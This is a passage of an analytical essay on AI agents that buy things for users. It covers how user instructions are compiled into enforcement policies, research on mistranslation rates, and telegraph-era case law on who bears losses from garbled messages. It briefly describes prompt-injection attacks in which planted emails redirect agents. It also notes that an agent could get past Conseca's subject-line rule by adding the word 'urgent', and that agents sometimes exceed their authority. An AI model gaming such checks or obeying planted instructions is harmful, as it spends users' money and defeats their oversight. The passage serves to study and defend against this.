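If the narrower record governs, the provider can't use one record to excuse a breach of the other. The user can still search both records for a reason to cancel. Agency law limits this through ratification, which normally makes a purchase binding if the principal learns that the agent exceeded its authority and keeps the goods anyway. A conflict rule could add a short deadline for objections, starting when the user learns of the purchase. The main drawback of the narrower-record rule is that it blocks some legitimate purchases. In the November example, it excludes six of the twelve hours the user asked for. It also leaves shops uncertain unless the system checks the user's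 words before each sale.

Dividing the records by party gives the shop the most certainty, since it only has to check the policy. The user can't cancel the sale by citing the instruction, but the provider still has to answer for a bad translation, even if the agent followed the policy. To deal with the $60 purchase, the rule must also hold the provider to the policy it helped to write, as well as to the user's words. Otherwise the provider could use a vague instruction to excuse a breach of a precise limit. Much of the remaining uncertainty falls on the provider, which can't know exactly how an auditor will read "cheap" but is best placed to ask the user before the agent acts. The rule also has a drawback for the user, who is left with an unwanted purchase and a claim against the provider.

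Dividing authority between the two records by function prevents arguments about whether the engine should have blocked an action, but it doesn't settle whether a completed sale stands. The user can argue that an error in translating the instruction into policy should cancel the sale, and the shop can reply that the engine allowed it. The parties would need a separate rule for the sale, and the obvious candidate is to let outsiders such as the shop rely on the policy.

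Looking for a shared meaning does the least to prevent opportunism, because each party can propose the reading that suits it and call it the shared one. The approach in *Daoust* limits this by preferring the overlap between the records, but it rules out as many legitimate purchases as the narrower-record rule. Sullivan's approach doesn't treat the overlap as the answer, but an auditor has to investigate purpose and context whenever two clear records conflict, and two careful auditors might disagree.

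Even if that investigation finds that the 23:30 denial was wrong, it will be too late for the user to make the purchase. Under all of these rules, legitimate actions stay blocked while the policy is too narrow. An agent could reduce this problem by consulting the user when a denied request seems to fit the instruction. The user could then approve a corrected policy at 23:31 and still catch a one-day offer, if they were awake and willing to be interrupted.

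## How much is lost in translation, and how consistently the words can be read

Every conflict rule trusts one record over the other at some point, so the choice of rule depends partly on which record more reliably shows what the user wanted. The policy is a poor guide if language models often mistranslate instructions, and the user's words are a poor guide if careful readers often disagree about what they mean.

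### Kinds of loss

When an agent turns "cheap" into a price limit of 50, it replaces a vague word with an exact rule. Sometimes the rule matches the word's meaning much less closely than a price limit does. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype in which a language model writes a new policy for each task. In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The generated policy lets the agent send an email only if it is from Alice, goes to a work.com address, and has "urgent" in the subject line.

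That rule checks the subject line for the word "urgent", whereas Alice meant that the matter itself should be urgent. It would block a reply headed "Re: server is down". Because the match is case-sensitive, it would also block "Urgent: server is down" but allow "not urgent: lunch on Friday". The agent writes the subject line, and Conseca returns the reason an email failed, so the agent could get any email to a colleague past the rule by adding the word. No sensible reading of "urgent" depends on a lower-case letter, whereas a limit of 50 is at least one sensible reading of "cheap".

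An agent can also drop a condition, as the assistant did when it passed on the request for running shoes without the instruction about returns. A policy can contain every condition and still lose the relationship between them. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a company that lets its finance managers make payments only in working hours. Someone must also have approved the invoice, unless the manager is using the company's network. The exception should lift only the approval requirement, but if the model writes it as a separate permission, managers on the company's network can also make payments at midnight. Every phrase in the requirement has a counterpart in the policy, so a reviewer who checks phrase by phrase will find nothing missing.

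Some terms have no equivalent in the policy's vocabulary. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, imagine a musician who shares an album through a web app and writes that band members may download any track. If the app's schema (the list of people, objects and attributes that a policy may mention) gives each user a single role, the policy can test only whether someone is a band member, so it would also let members of every other band on the app download the tracks. The policy can express what the musician meant only if the schema connects each track to an album, each album to a band and each band to its members. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect this mistake, because they all use the same schema.

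A policy language can limit which instructions a system can enforce. Cedar, which AWS uses, evaluates each request without any memory of earlier ones. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) note in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that this makes it a poor fit for tasks in which the order of actions matters. An instruction such as "check with me first" depends on order, so Cedar can enforce it only if other software records that the agent has asked and passes that fact along with the request. Payment designs have similar gaps. Mastercard's specification, for example, records colours and sizes but does not enforce them.

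In other cases, the model that writes the policy lacks information that the instruction depends on. Conseca gives this model only material that the developer trusts, such as the user's request, email addresses and file names, because incoming emails may contain an attacker's instructions. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the model has to write a policy for tasks it can't see.

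*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by letting the policy change during the task. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. The initial policy lets the agent only find that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy that includes the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, checks whether the new policy permits anything that the old one did not, and any expansion needs approval. An auditor would need the colleague's email as well as the user's instruction, because the instruction refers to the list without repeating it.

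Finally, a developer may tell the agent to leave something out. *An Illustrated Guide to AP2 (Agent Payment Protocol)* (ArthurChiao, 2025) reproduces the instructions for the shopping agent in an AP2 demonstration. The agent asks what the user wants to buy and writes a description. Its mandate has the same fields as the Intent Mandate of version 0.1, but the agent is instructed, "Do not include any user guidance on price in the intent mandate". It uses the user's price preference only to filter the products it recommends.

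The instructions give no reason for the omission. A plausible one is that the merchant will see the mandate, as the agent must warn the user, and a merchant who knows a buyer's limit has little reason to offer a lower price. In the session that ArthurChiao logged, the mandate was for a refundable "espresso coffee maker", and the merchant's agent returned three carts, at $89.99, $249.00 and $599.99. The user was present and saw the prices before choosing a cart, so the omission did little harm and may have helped.

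Omitting the price limit would be a serious mistake if the user were away. A mandate like this one would permit the $599.99 machine, and only the conversation would show that the user had asked for something under $100. The same guide describes mandates for absent users as including price limits, so the demonstration is not a model for that case. The missing price still complicates the auditor's work, because it may be an error or a design choice. To tell which, the auditor needs the agent's own instructions as well as the user's.

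### How often models write the wrong policy

To measure how often a translation fails, researchers need a precise test of success. Vatsa and colleagues compare sets of requests. Let `P` be the requests that a policy permits, `L` the requests that it must permit and `U` the requests that it may permit. The policy passes if

`L ⊆ P ⊆ U`

which means that it permits everything in `L` and nothing outside `U`. A policy that denies something in `L` is too narrow, and one that permits something outside `U` is too broad. A solver can test both conditions for every possible request at once, so the result does not depend on which examples a tester happened to choose.

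If `L` and `U` are the same, only one set of permissions passes, and the test matches the earlier definition of fidelity. If the text leaves some cases open, `U` is larger than `L`, and the policy may allow or forbid those cases. The same idea can describe the range of reasonable readings that agency law allows. The purchase of 14 November lies outside `U` on any reading of "Nov 11 night". The one at 23:30 on the 11th belongs in `L`, because nearly everyone would expect the agent to make it. A limit of $30 or $50 for headphones falls between `L` and `U`.

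In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues used tests of this kind on 375 synthetic workplace rules. For each rule, a model received the English text and a schema and had one attempt to write a Cedar policy. The policy counted as correct only if it was valid and passed every check. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, two of the leading models of 2026, wrote correct policies for 33.6% and 30.7% of the rules, respectively.

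Nearly all of the wrong policies passed ordinary software validation. Every policy from Claude Opus 5 was valid, including the 260 that were wrong, as were about 98% of those from GPT-6 Astra. A provider that checks only syntax and references would have put almost all of the wrong policies into service. The wrong policies were rarely complete failures, since the average policy from either model passed more than 70% of its checks, but a policy that gets most points right can still permit the purchase that led to the complaint.

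These percentages would be a misleading estimate of how often shopping agents make errors. The rules combine thresholds, time limits, exceptions and requirements that two different people approve a step, while someone shopping for shoes may set only two or three conditions. The checks also came from an automated pipeline, and Zhou and colleagues reviewed only a sample of them for faithfulness. A model may have lost the point for a defensible reading of an ambiguous rule.

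Vatsa and colleagues used a firmer standard of comparison, a reference policy that an ordinary program compiled from each of 200 structured specifications. A language model then rewrote each specification in prose, as an organisation might phrase it. GPT-6-Luna had to use this prose and the schema to recover a policy that permitted exactly the same requests as the reference. It succeeded in 132 cases, or 66%.

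AutoCedar, the system built by Vatsa and colleagues, used the same model and succeeded in 178 cases, or 89%. It splits the text into sentences and has the model draft one small condition for each. A reviewer approves or rejects every condition before the model writes the full policy. A solver then checks the policy against the approved conditions. The reviewer can be a person, but they have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers. The improvement suggests that many errors arise when a model handles a whole text at once, and that a provider could avoid a good share of them.

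On 100 tasks from another set, Vatsa and colleagues' CedarBench, GPT-5.5 at a low-effort setting produced a passing policy for 85 in one attempt. Failure rates therefore ranged from 15% to nearly 70% across tests that used different models, prompts and rules. A provider that wants an auditor to presume its policies are faithful would have to measure its own system's failure rate on instructions like those its users give.

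Direct translation had more trouble with texts that people wrote for real use. Vatsa and colleagues derived 316 access requests with known answers from three sets of software requirements, for a course registration system, a conference manager and a medical records system. Each method had to write its own schema as well as the policy. Direct translation's schemas could express 253 of the requests, but its policies decided only 109 correctly. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270, and its policies decided 268 correctly.

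The medical records show why a flexible vocabulary can be a disadvantage. The directly generated schema used generic resources and broad actions, so it could express 189 of the 208 medical requests, slightly more than AutoCedar's 181. But it got only 51 right, because its terms were too broad to separate requests the requirements allowed from those they prohibited. Some requests couldn't be expressed because the source sentences described workflow instead of permissions, so these were not translation failures.

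Studies of Rego, the policy language in Liu and colleagues' drafts, often use tests that can repeat the translation's errors. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) counts a policy as correct if it compiles, passes a style check and gives the right answer on sample requests that it should allow or deny. This standard is reasonable if someone independent chose the samples, but in *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), the system generates them itself from the components it extracted from the text. If it misread size 8 as size 9, it would write a test for size 9, and the wrong policy would pass.

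Vatsa and colleagues' results show how often this can happen. AutoCedar finished 197 of its 200 cases, and all 197 policies were formally proven to pass the tests that AutoCedar had derived from the text. Nineteen of them, almost one in ten, still differed from the reference policy because the tests were wrong.

Translation can be more reliable when a design uses a small, fixed vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on 1,024 rules from one synthetic organisation, all using the same six actions and schema. The model wrote correct policies for 8% of new rule combinations from that organisation before this training and 95% (243 of 256) afterwards. AP2's ten typed constraints resemble that organisation's rules more than they resemble an open-ended policy language, so a provider might achieve similar reliability on prices, dates and payees, but the result is weak evidence of how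 well a model would choose shoes that count as "cool".

### Too broad or too narrow

The experiments disagree about whether wrong policies are more often too broad or too narrow, partly because they look for different things.

The best evidence on whether mistranslation makes policies too broad or too narrow comes from the 19 policies AutoCedar got wrong. Sixteen were too broad, two were too narrow, and one was both. The sample is small, and Vatsa and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for the 68 errors that direct translation made. Still, the pattern fits the example of the finance managers, in which an exception became a general permission. If most mistranslations make the policy too broad, an auditor who consults the user's words will usually narrow it, and letting the policy override those words will usually enlarge the agent's authority.

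Tsai and Bagdasarian found the opposite problem. They wrote 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files or reporting on system logs, and ran each five times with an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14 tasks without any policy, but only 12 with Conseca's generated policies, which blocked steps that the task did not strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it. Blocking them was correct on a literal reading of the task, but a user who asked for a summary would have been happy for the agent to create the file, and the agent couldn't find another way.

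A fixed policy that forbade only deletion did about as well, at 12.2 tasks. The generated policies were better at stopping unwanted actions. When Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems, Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The deletion-only policy did not prevent the forwarding.

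Shi and colleagues checked for overly broad policies only by measuring how often attacks succeeded. They tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. With policies written by GPT-4o, the attackers' success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent did its tasks about as well as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. When a person reviewed the initial policy on AgentDojo and every later expansion of it, no attack succeeded.

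This is strong evidence that imperfect policies can still protect users, but weaker evidence that the policies matched the users' instructions. Suppose a user sets a limit of $50 and the model writes a policy that allows $500. If the agent completes the task for $40 and no attacker exploits the higher limit, the policy scores perfectly on both measures. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task may lead to a policy with more permissions than the task needs.

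A high rate of blocked actions is even harder to interpret. Mondl and colleagues, who work at Sondera, a company that makes software for controlling agents, translated an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records into Cedar. Other researchers had written software by hand to enforce 23 of those rules. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the generated policies, in every test condition the policies blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that attempted to change a record.

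Many of those blocks may have been correct. Two of the most frequently triggered rules required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before changing anything, and an agent that skipped those steps broke the rules. But Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the rulebook the policies enforced, not whether agents could still do useful work, so a faulty policy that blocked every change would have scored even better. They warn that developers may switch off protection that is too restrictive.

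The same experiment also suggests that the policies missed some violations. In 300 ordinary runs with the agent's basic tools, the handwritten rules classed 39.0% as unsafe, while the generated policies blocked only 30.3%. If both figures describe the same runs, the policies let through at least 26 unsafe runs, even though they were supposed to cover more rules. Mondl and colleagues write that their block rate is consistently higher than the unsafe rate, but their results for the basic tools contradict this, both with and without attacks.

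The measures of success in these experiments are too different for their percentages to be comparable.

| Experiment | What the model translated | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 375 synthetic workplace rules | The policy passes every check | 33.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.7% for Claude Opus 5 |
| Vatsa and colleagues, reference policies | 200 synthetic workplace rules | The policy permits the same requests as the reference | 66% directly, 89% with AutoCedar |
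| Vatsa and colleagues, real documents | Three sets of software requirements | The policy decides a request correctly | 109 of 316 directly, 268 of 316 with AutoCedar |
| Tsai and Bagdasarian | 20 office tasks | The agent completes the task | 12 with generated policies, 14 with none |
| Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo tasks | The attack fails and the task still succeeds | Attack success falls from 39.9% to 1.0% |
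| Mondl and colleagues | 88 synthetic rules for medical records | The policy blocks the run | 94–100% of runs that tried to change a record |

Only the experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Vatsa and colleagues compare the policy with an independent account of what the text meant. In both, even strong models made enough mistakes that an auditor should treat a valid policy as an attempt to express what the user meant, not as proof of it.

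### One text, several policies

A policy engine always returns the same result for the same input, but the model that writes the policy often does not. Vatsa and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to write schemas and policies for 221 tasks. It produced valid files for 155 of them on the first attempt and for 199 within three attempts, with the same instructions each time.

Zhou and colleagues' training data suggest that the policies vary in meaning as well as syntax. During training, a small model wrote several policies for each rule, and at least one was correct for 61% of the rules. When the same model had a single attempt at each of a separate set of test rules, it was correct only about 43% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of rules differ and the model was still learning when it wrote the first policies, but it suggests that the model often wrote both a correct and an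 incorrect policy from the same words.

This weakens the claim that the policy fixed a definite answer before the agent acted. It did, but compiling the same instruction again might have produced a different answer. Two users who give the same assistant the same instruction on the same day could receive different permissions. An auditor also can't check a disputed policy by running the model again, because a different result wouldn't show which policy was wrong.

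Running the model many times on the same instruction would help identify instructions that are unclear or difficult. If half of the attempts allow a purchase and half forbid it, the instruction was probably one of these, and the agent should have asked the user. Agreement between attempts is less informative because they can all be wrong. This happened for more than a third of the rules in Zhou and colleagues' training data, and some of those attempts may have been wrong in the same way.

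### Reading the words themselves

A user's words can be ambiguous even when none of them is vague, which matters if an auditor goes back to them because the policy is unreliable. The musician in Vatsa and colleagues' example writes that band members may download any track, and then that "The producer may also download any track". The second sentence could give the producer a separate right to download, or it could mean that a band member has to be the producer too. Most readers would choose the separate right because of the word "also", but software that matches sentences to rules could produce either rule.

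A more common difficulty is that texts leave things unstated. A text that lists three people who may download a track may or may not exclude everyone else. When the text is unclear on this, AutoCedar asks its reviewer whether the list is complete. Instructions to agents have the same gap. If a user asks for running shoes and mentions neither socks nor delivery, most people would say that the agent may not add socks, but would expect it to pay a reasonable delivery charge.

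People can settle many of these questions easily, but an auditor needs some evidence that other readers would agree. Courts face a similar task when they look for the "ordinary meaning" of a statute or contract, which is what ordinary speakers would understand it to mean. Judges often consult dictionaries, but according to *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), large surveys of the public have shown that dictionaries do not always match how ordinary people understand legal texts. Some scholars prefer to search large collections of everyday writing for patterns in how people use a word.

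Language models look like a quicker way to do the same thing, since they learn from enormous amounts of ordinary writing. Purushothama and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, note that American federal judges' opinions already include questions put to language models about "landscaping" and "physically restrained". An auditor could ask a model whether 23:30 on 11 November counts as "Nov 11 night".

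Purushothama and colleagues doubt that models are ready to analyse ordinary meaning, and write in their subtitle that large-scale pretraining "is not sufficient" to prepare them for it. They also note that legal theorists disagree about how to establish an ordinary meaning. A model's answer is therefore hard to verify, because there may be no agreed answer to compare it with.

The auditor must also choose how to word the question to the model. *Speaking of Language* (2026) gives an example from an insurance dispute, in which the model has to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "landscaping" and then say whether a man called John is covered, "yes or no". The model can't answer that speakers would be divided, which an auditor needs to know about a word such as "cheap". Asking what share of speakers would say yes might produce a more useful answer, but the model could also give a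 precise number that has no basis.

An auditor who does consult a model should at least record the exact question and the answer. A judge quoted in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* recommends the same for courts. It also makes sense to ask the question in several wordings and to use a model from a different company than the one whose model wrote the policy, since two copies of one model may share a misreading. Similarly, if AutoCedar's model reviewer keeps objecting to a draft, a model from another family decides which objections are right.

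Agency law also considers what the agent knew about the particular user, so even a perfect measure of ordinary meaning would not settle the question. A survey of how the public understands "cheap" is irrelevant if the user had already told the assistant what they meant by it. Anyone asking a model to interpret the word would have to include the relevant conversation, and whoever selects the extracts could influence the answer.

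The reviewer in Claude Code, a model that reads instructions with the conversation in front of it, missed 17% of the real cases in which an agent had gone too far. That is a lower failure rate than most of those for direct translation, but the reviewer's task is easier in one respect. It judges a single action that is already defined, while a policy has to anticipate every action the agent might take. An auditor also judges actions that are already defined, so the original instruction may be more reliable as a standard for judging a purchase afterward than as a source of rules beforehand.

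Human readers don't always agree either. Vatsa and colleagues gave 14 people some requirements, a specific access request and extracts from two anonymous policies, and asked which policy handled the request better. Readers preferred AutoCedar's policy in 52 of 56 answers for a medical records system and in 30 of 42 for a school gradebook. Because the readers were comparing policies rather than interpreting the text on their own, these figures don't measure agreement about meaning. But they suggest that agreement depends heavily on the case, and that a single rate of agreement for "natural language" would be as misleading as a single rate of translation errors.

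To test agreement directly, researchers could simply give several people the same instruction and list of possible purchases, and ask each person separately which ones the agent may make. Purchases that everyone allows would belong in `L`, and those that everyone forbids would lie outside `U`. The rest would show where the wording doesn't settle what is allowed. Readers of the November instruction would probably agree about the purchase on the 14th but disagree about the price limit.

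### No user to ask

In most of the translation experiments, the instructions did not express what anyone actually wanted. Zhou and colleagues' software selected combinations of rules, and GPT-5.5 turned them into English. Vatsa and colleagues built their 200 cases in much the same way. A language model drafted most of the medical policy that Mondl and colleagues translated, and Tsai and Bagdasarian invented their 20 tasks. People wrote the three sets of software requirements, but the expected answers came from another team's annotations and from Vatsa and colleagues' own judgement.

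These experiments therefore measure how well a model recovers a meaning that was precise before anyone put it into words. They can't measure what happens when a user has no precise meaning in mind. Someone who says "something cheap" may not have a limit until they see a price. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that their test prose is more explicit than real requirements documents. A remark to a shopping assistant is less explicit still. But the rules in these tests are more intricate than most shopping requests, so the results could overstate or understate the errors ordinary users face. Tsai and Bagdasarian say that a full evaluation will need data from real applications.

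The most informative study would ask the people who gave the instructions what they meant. Researchers could collect real instructions, have a model write policies from them, and look for actions that a policy permits but another plausible reading of the instruction forbids, or the reverse. Software can already find such actions. When a policy fails one of AutoCedar's checks, the solver can usually produce a specific request that the policy decides wrongly, and the same method can compare two policies. Users could then say, without reading any code, whether they would have wanted, for example, a $50 purchase at 03:00 on 14 November.

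Researchers would need to ask the user soon after the instruction and before the user learned what the agent had bought, because hindsight could change the answers. They would also have to include purchases that the policy blocked.

The answers could also improve the policy before the agent acts. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a small model tried to repair its own policies. Its success rate rose by 2 percentage points when it was told only that a policy was wrong, and from 43% to 64% when it was told which check had failed and given a specific example where the solver had one. Those checks were written in advance. A shopping agent has no such checks, and only the user can say whether an example is wrong.

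## Who bears the cost of a mistranslation

Even a careful translation system will sometimes produce a wrong policy, and an agent may spend money under it before anyone notices. The record that should govern the resulting dispute may depend on who is involved. The agent provider received the user's words, while a shop or a bank usually received only the policy. A regulator inspecting a company's agents took no part in the purchase and mainly wants to know whether the company obeyed the law.

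Courts dealt with a similar problem with telegrams. The sender wrote a message on a form, an operator transmitted it, and a clerk at the other end wrote it out for delivery. If the company dropped a word, the sender and the receiver held different texts of the same message, and each could reasonably have acted on the text they had.

### The rifles and the laths

In *Henkel v Pape*, an English case of 1870, a buyer telegraphed an order for three rifles. The message arrived with "the" in place of "three", and the seller took it to mean the larger number they had discussed. The court held that the buyer did not have to accept the larger order.

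The U.S. Eighth Circuit later explained the English and Canadian courts' reasoning in *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Cowin & Co* (1927). Those courts regarded the telegraph company as an agent authorized only to transmit the message in the sender's own terms. A company that sent different words had exceeded its authority, so its mistake did not bind the sender. The same reasoning would protect a user whose provider wrote a policy that the instruction did not support, because actual authority extends only to what the user's words reasonably conveyed.

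Maine's highest court took the opposite view in 1887. A lumber dealer in Bangor asked Western Union to telegraph an offer to a customer in Philadelphia: "Will sell 800M laths, delivered at your wharf, two ten net cash". He was offering 800,000 laths, which are thin strips of wood, at $2.10 per thousand. The company left out "ten". The customer accepted immediately, and when letters revealed the mistake, he insisted on the price in his copy. The dealer shipped the laths at $2.00 and sued the company for the difference.

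In *Ayer v. Western Union Telegraph Co*, Western Union replied that the dealer had never been obliged to sell at $2.00, so he had chosen to take the loss. Judge Emery therefore had to decide which text governed the sale before deciding what the company owed. He thought the question "not easy of solution" because either answer would hurt someone innocent. The dealer had never offered to sell at $2.00, but the customer might already have resold the laths, relying on the telegram.

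Emery put the loss on whoever had chosen to use the telegraph, because a person making an offer can choose how to send it, while the receiver has to take the message as it comes. If receivers couldn't safely act on telegrams, he wrote, business would be "seriously hampered and delayed". The delivered text therefore governed the sale. The dealer's own text showed the company's error, and the company had to pay him ten cents per thousand, or $80. A rule that used the policy in disputes with outsiders and the user's words in disputes with the provider would work the same way.

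Despite this protection, good faith might require the receiver to investigate before acting if anything in the message, the circumstances or the parties' earlier dealings suggested an error. The protection did not cover forged telegrams, because the supposed sender had not chosen to use the telegraph.

### A company the sender could not supervise

Two years later, Tennessee's Supreme Court agreed with the English courts. Brokers in Birmingham, Alabama, had telegraphed a Memphis produce firm for a price on meat, and the firm's reply of "six sixty" per hundred pounds arrived as "six thirty". The brokers ordered 25,000 pounds and refused to pay more than the price they had seen, so the firm received $1,575 instead of $1,650.

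The seller argued that the telegraph company was its agent and had committed it to the lower price. Folkes rejected this in *Pepper v. Telegraph Co*. The seller had written one price and the buyer had read another, so they had never agreed. He compared the company to an independent contractor because a sender could not choose the operators or oversee their work. A customer is not usually liable for an independent contractor's negligence. Making senders responsible for every error could also ruin them, since a single wrong word can change a price or quantity by any amount.

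Folkes also answered the argument that receivers need protection. A receiver knows that he has the telegraph company's copy of the message, which may not match the original. If he acts on a garbled telegram and loses money, he can sue the company himself. In a Pennsylvania case Folkes discussed, an order for two bouquets arrived as an order for two hundred, and the receiver recovered his losses from the company.

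Both arguments apply to agents. The user chose to send an agent, as the lumber dealer chose to send a telegram. But the user can't supervise the model that writes the policy, and a shop that knows it is dealing with an agent also knows that a machine has interpreted someone's wishes. Which argument fits better may depend on how the shop came to deal with the agent. A shop that built an interface to attract agents' orders also chose this way of communicating, so Emery's reason for protecting the shop is weaker.

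The same point narrows the difference between the two American decisions. In the Tennessee case, the brokers had used the telegraph first, to ask for the quotation. Folkes noted that, under an older Vermont decision, this would have made the telegraph company the brokers' agent rather than the seller's. The brokers might therefore have lost in Maine as well.

The number of decisions on each side is a poor guide to which rule is better. A note in *Harvard Law Review Volume 1* described the Maine decision as consistent with the American authorities. Folkes went through those authorities and found that most involved no transmission error. The courts were only deciding which paper counted as the original for evidence. He knew of one decision that had held a sender to a garbled message, a Georgia case in which a price of "sixty-four" for turpentine arrived as "sixty". Counsel there had evidently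 not found the Maine case.

In *Des Arc Oil Mill v. Western Union Telegraph Company* (1918), Arkansas's Chief Justice McCulloch adopted the Maine rule as the majority view, citing eight decisions for it and three against. Folkes had dismissed three of those eight as irrelevant. In 1927 the Eighth Circuit still called the conflict "irreconcilable".

In that case, Western Union argued that it was not the sender's agent. This helped the company because a sender who isn't bound by the wrong terms may have no loss to claim. An agent provider whose terms say it acts for nobody could try the same argument against a user. But the argument would also give the user a reason to refuse the sale, and the shop might then claim its losses from the provider.

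### What the intermediary owes

The courts disagreed about the sale, but those in Maine, Tennessee and Arkansas all held the telegraph company responsible for its negligence. Western Union used its printed forms to try to avoid this liability. A sender could pay an extra half of the normal charge to have the message telegraphed back to the first office for comparison. If the sender didn't, the company limited its liability to the price of the telegram, even when its own staff had been negligent.

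Emery held the term void. Telegraph companies enjoyed valuable public privileges and owed the public care in return, and he saw no reason customers should pay extra to guard against the companies' own carelessness. He admitted many courts in other states disagreed. Smith, who dissented in the Arkansas case, pointed out that the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld such terms.

An agent provider could write a similar term, under which a user who skips the confirmation screen accepts the risk of a mistranslation. The objection based on public privileges would not always apply, since telegraph companies had rights, such as compulsory purchase of land, that a software company lacks. Emery's other reason, that the company had complete control of its staff and instruments, applies more easily, because a provider decides how its software turns instructions into policies and what checks it runs.

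Repeating a telegram was also a better test than most confirmation screens, because the sender could compare the repeated words with the original. An agent's user has to compare their request with a description of the compiled policy, and the description may leave out the part that is wrong.

The Arkansas case shows the danger of an incomplete confirmation. In 1916 an oil mill offered 850 tons of cotton seed at $64 a ton, using the code word "completingly" for those terms. The operator sent "completely", which changed the price to $63. The buyer accepted by telephone, but neither side mentioned the price, so each confirmed a different deal. The buyer's written confirmation, sent within the hour, stated $63 and exposed the mistake. An approval screen that omits the date or size of a purchase is as uninformative as that telephone call.

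When the mill complained, Western Union wrongly reported that it had sent the message correctly. The mill relied on this and demanded the full price from the buyer, but dropped the demand once it learned the truth. A provider could mislead a user in the same way if its support staff checked a complaint only against the enforcement log.

Negligence is harder to judge for a language model than for a telegraph operator. A missing word in a telegram is plainly an error, but "cheap" can reasonably be translated into a policy in several ways. A provider that relied on one unchecked attempt could still be negligent, although it may correctly argue that even the best models make mistakes. Vatsa and colleagues' experiments showed that checking a policy in small parts prevents many of these mistakes.

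Emery did not hold telegraph companies responsible for errors that careful work could not have prevented. But Western Union offered no evidence of how "ten" had disappeared, so the court presumed the company was at fault. The same presumption would support holding gaps in a provider's records against the provider.

The amount owed can be less than the full price of the purchase. In the Maine case, the dealer recovered the difference between the $2.00 he received and the market price of the laths. The Georgia court also used the market price, because nobody had shown that the buyers would have paid the price in the original telegram. Folkes added that the sender had to act as a prudent person would after making such a mistake himself. The sender should let the buyer keep the goods at the wrong price if that cost less than shipping them home.

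Western Union took this further in the Arkansas case and argued that the mill should have broken its contract and sold the seed elsewhere while the market price was still high. McCulloch disagreed, saying the mill had to limit its losses but did not have to break its contract to save Western Union money. Similarly, an agent's user would be expected to return an unwanted item if the shop's ordinary terms allowed it, but not to cheat an innocent shop to save the provider money.

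### Wrong picks that the user approved

Unlike the lumber dealer, who never saw the text that reached his customer, an agent's user often sees the order before it goes to the shop, and the rules for agent payments may give the user's approval considerable weight.

AP2's overview lists the parties who might be held accountable for a fraudulent or mistaken purchase: the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the payment network and the payment processor. AP2 aims to supply evidence that helps payment networks decide which of them is accountable. The version 0.1 specification was more detailed. According to *Protocol Deep Dive* (2026), an unofficial guide to that version, it included an illustrative liability table that separated wrong picks the user had approved from those the user had not, and also covered cases such as stolen accounts and merchants who failed to deliver.

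According to the guide, version 0.1 was meant to assign liability to a user, merchant or card issuer, and to an AI agent only if a "load-bearing decision" by the agent was wrong. But software can't pay a claim, so some company has to pay for the agent's wrong decision. The agent provider is the obvious candidate because it runs the software.

The size 9 shoes are a wrong pick that the user approved. That approval can protect the shop without excusing the provider, so a table that assigns each kind of error to one party would fit this case badly.

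Purchases made while the user is away are harder to classify because the user has approved some conditions but has never seen the cart. Under version 0.1, a merchant that found the mandate insufficient could bring the user back to choose from a short list of products. *Protocol Deep Dive* explains that this choice moved accountability to the user. The merchant could also ask further questions and have the mandate updated.

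If the user disputes a card payment and the bank reverses it, the merchant can contest the reversal. Version 0.1 let merchants submit the mandates as evidence, but the card network's rules governed their use. Since the mandates don't have to contain the user's own words, an adjudicator who sees only the merchant's evidence may settle the dispute fairly between the user and the merchant but miss the provider's mistake.

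Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which the same guide dates to October 2025, focuses on proving that an agent is genuine. This helps when an impostor pretends to be someone's agent, the modern equivalent of a forged telegram, but it does not establish whether a genuine agent understood its user.

The UNIDROIT Principles, non-binding rules that businesses can adopt for international contracts, also distinguish between kinds of mistake. UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* covers the rule that an error in expressing or transmitting a statement counts as the mistake of the person who made the statement. This is close to Emery's starting point, but the sender can still cancel the contract if the mistake meets the ordinary requirements for cancellation.

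The Principles distinguish errors in transmission from cases where a message arrives correctly but the receiver misunderstands it. A mistranslated instruction could be either, depending on who is in dispute. If the user is in dispute with the shop, it looks like a transmission error, because the provider garbled the message on the way. It is a misunderstanding in a dispute between the user and the provider, because the words reached the provider intact and its software misinterpreted them. The user may therefore have to answer to the shop for an error that would count as the provider's in a claim against the provider.

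### The user and the provider on 14 November

The user's words should govern in a dispute between the user and the provider, so the $50 purchase of 14 November was unauthorised. The provider has a partial defence, because the wrong dates came from the authorization server. If the provider kept its agent's proposal, it can show that it did not introduce the error. Western Union failed to show this in the Maine case.

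However, the provider's agent still made the purchase. On the 14th, it had a token that permitted the purchase, but it also had the user's instruction, which did not. A human assistant with both would have noticed that the night of the 11th had passed and asked before buying anything. Even if the provider is not to blame for the wrong dates in the token, it may still be responsible for using the token three days late.

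The user's loss could be much less than $50. If the shop offers free returns, the loss might be only the trouble of sending the item back. If the user keeps an item worth $45 to them, a full refund would be hard to justify. The user could claim more if the delay had caused a further loss, such as paying someone else for a replacement at short notice, though the provider would probably argue that it could not have foreseen this.

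### The user, the shop and the bank

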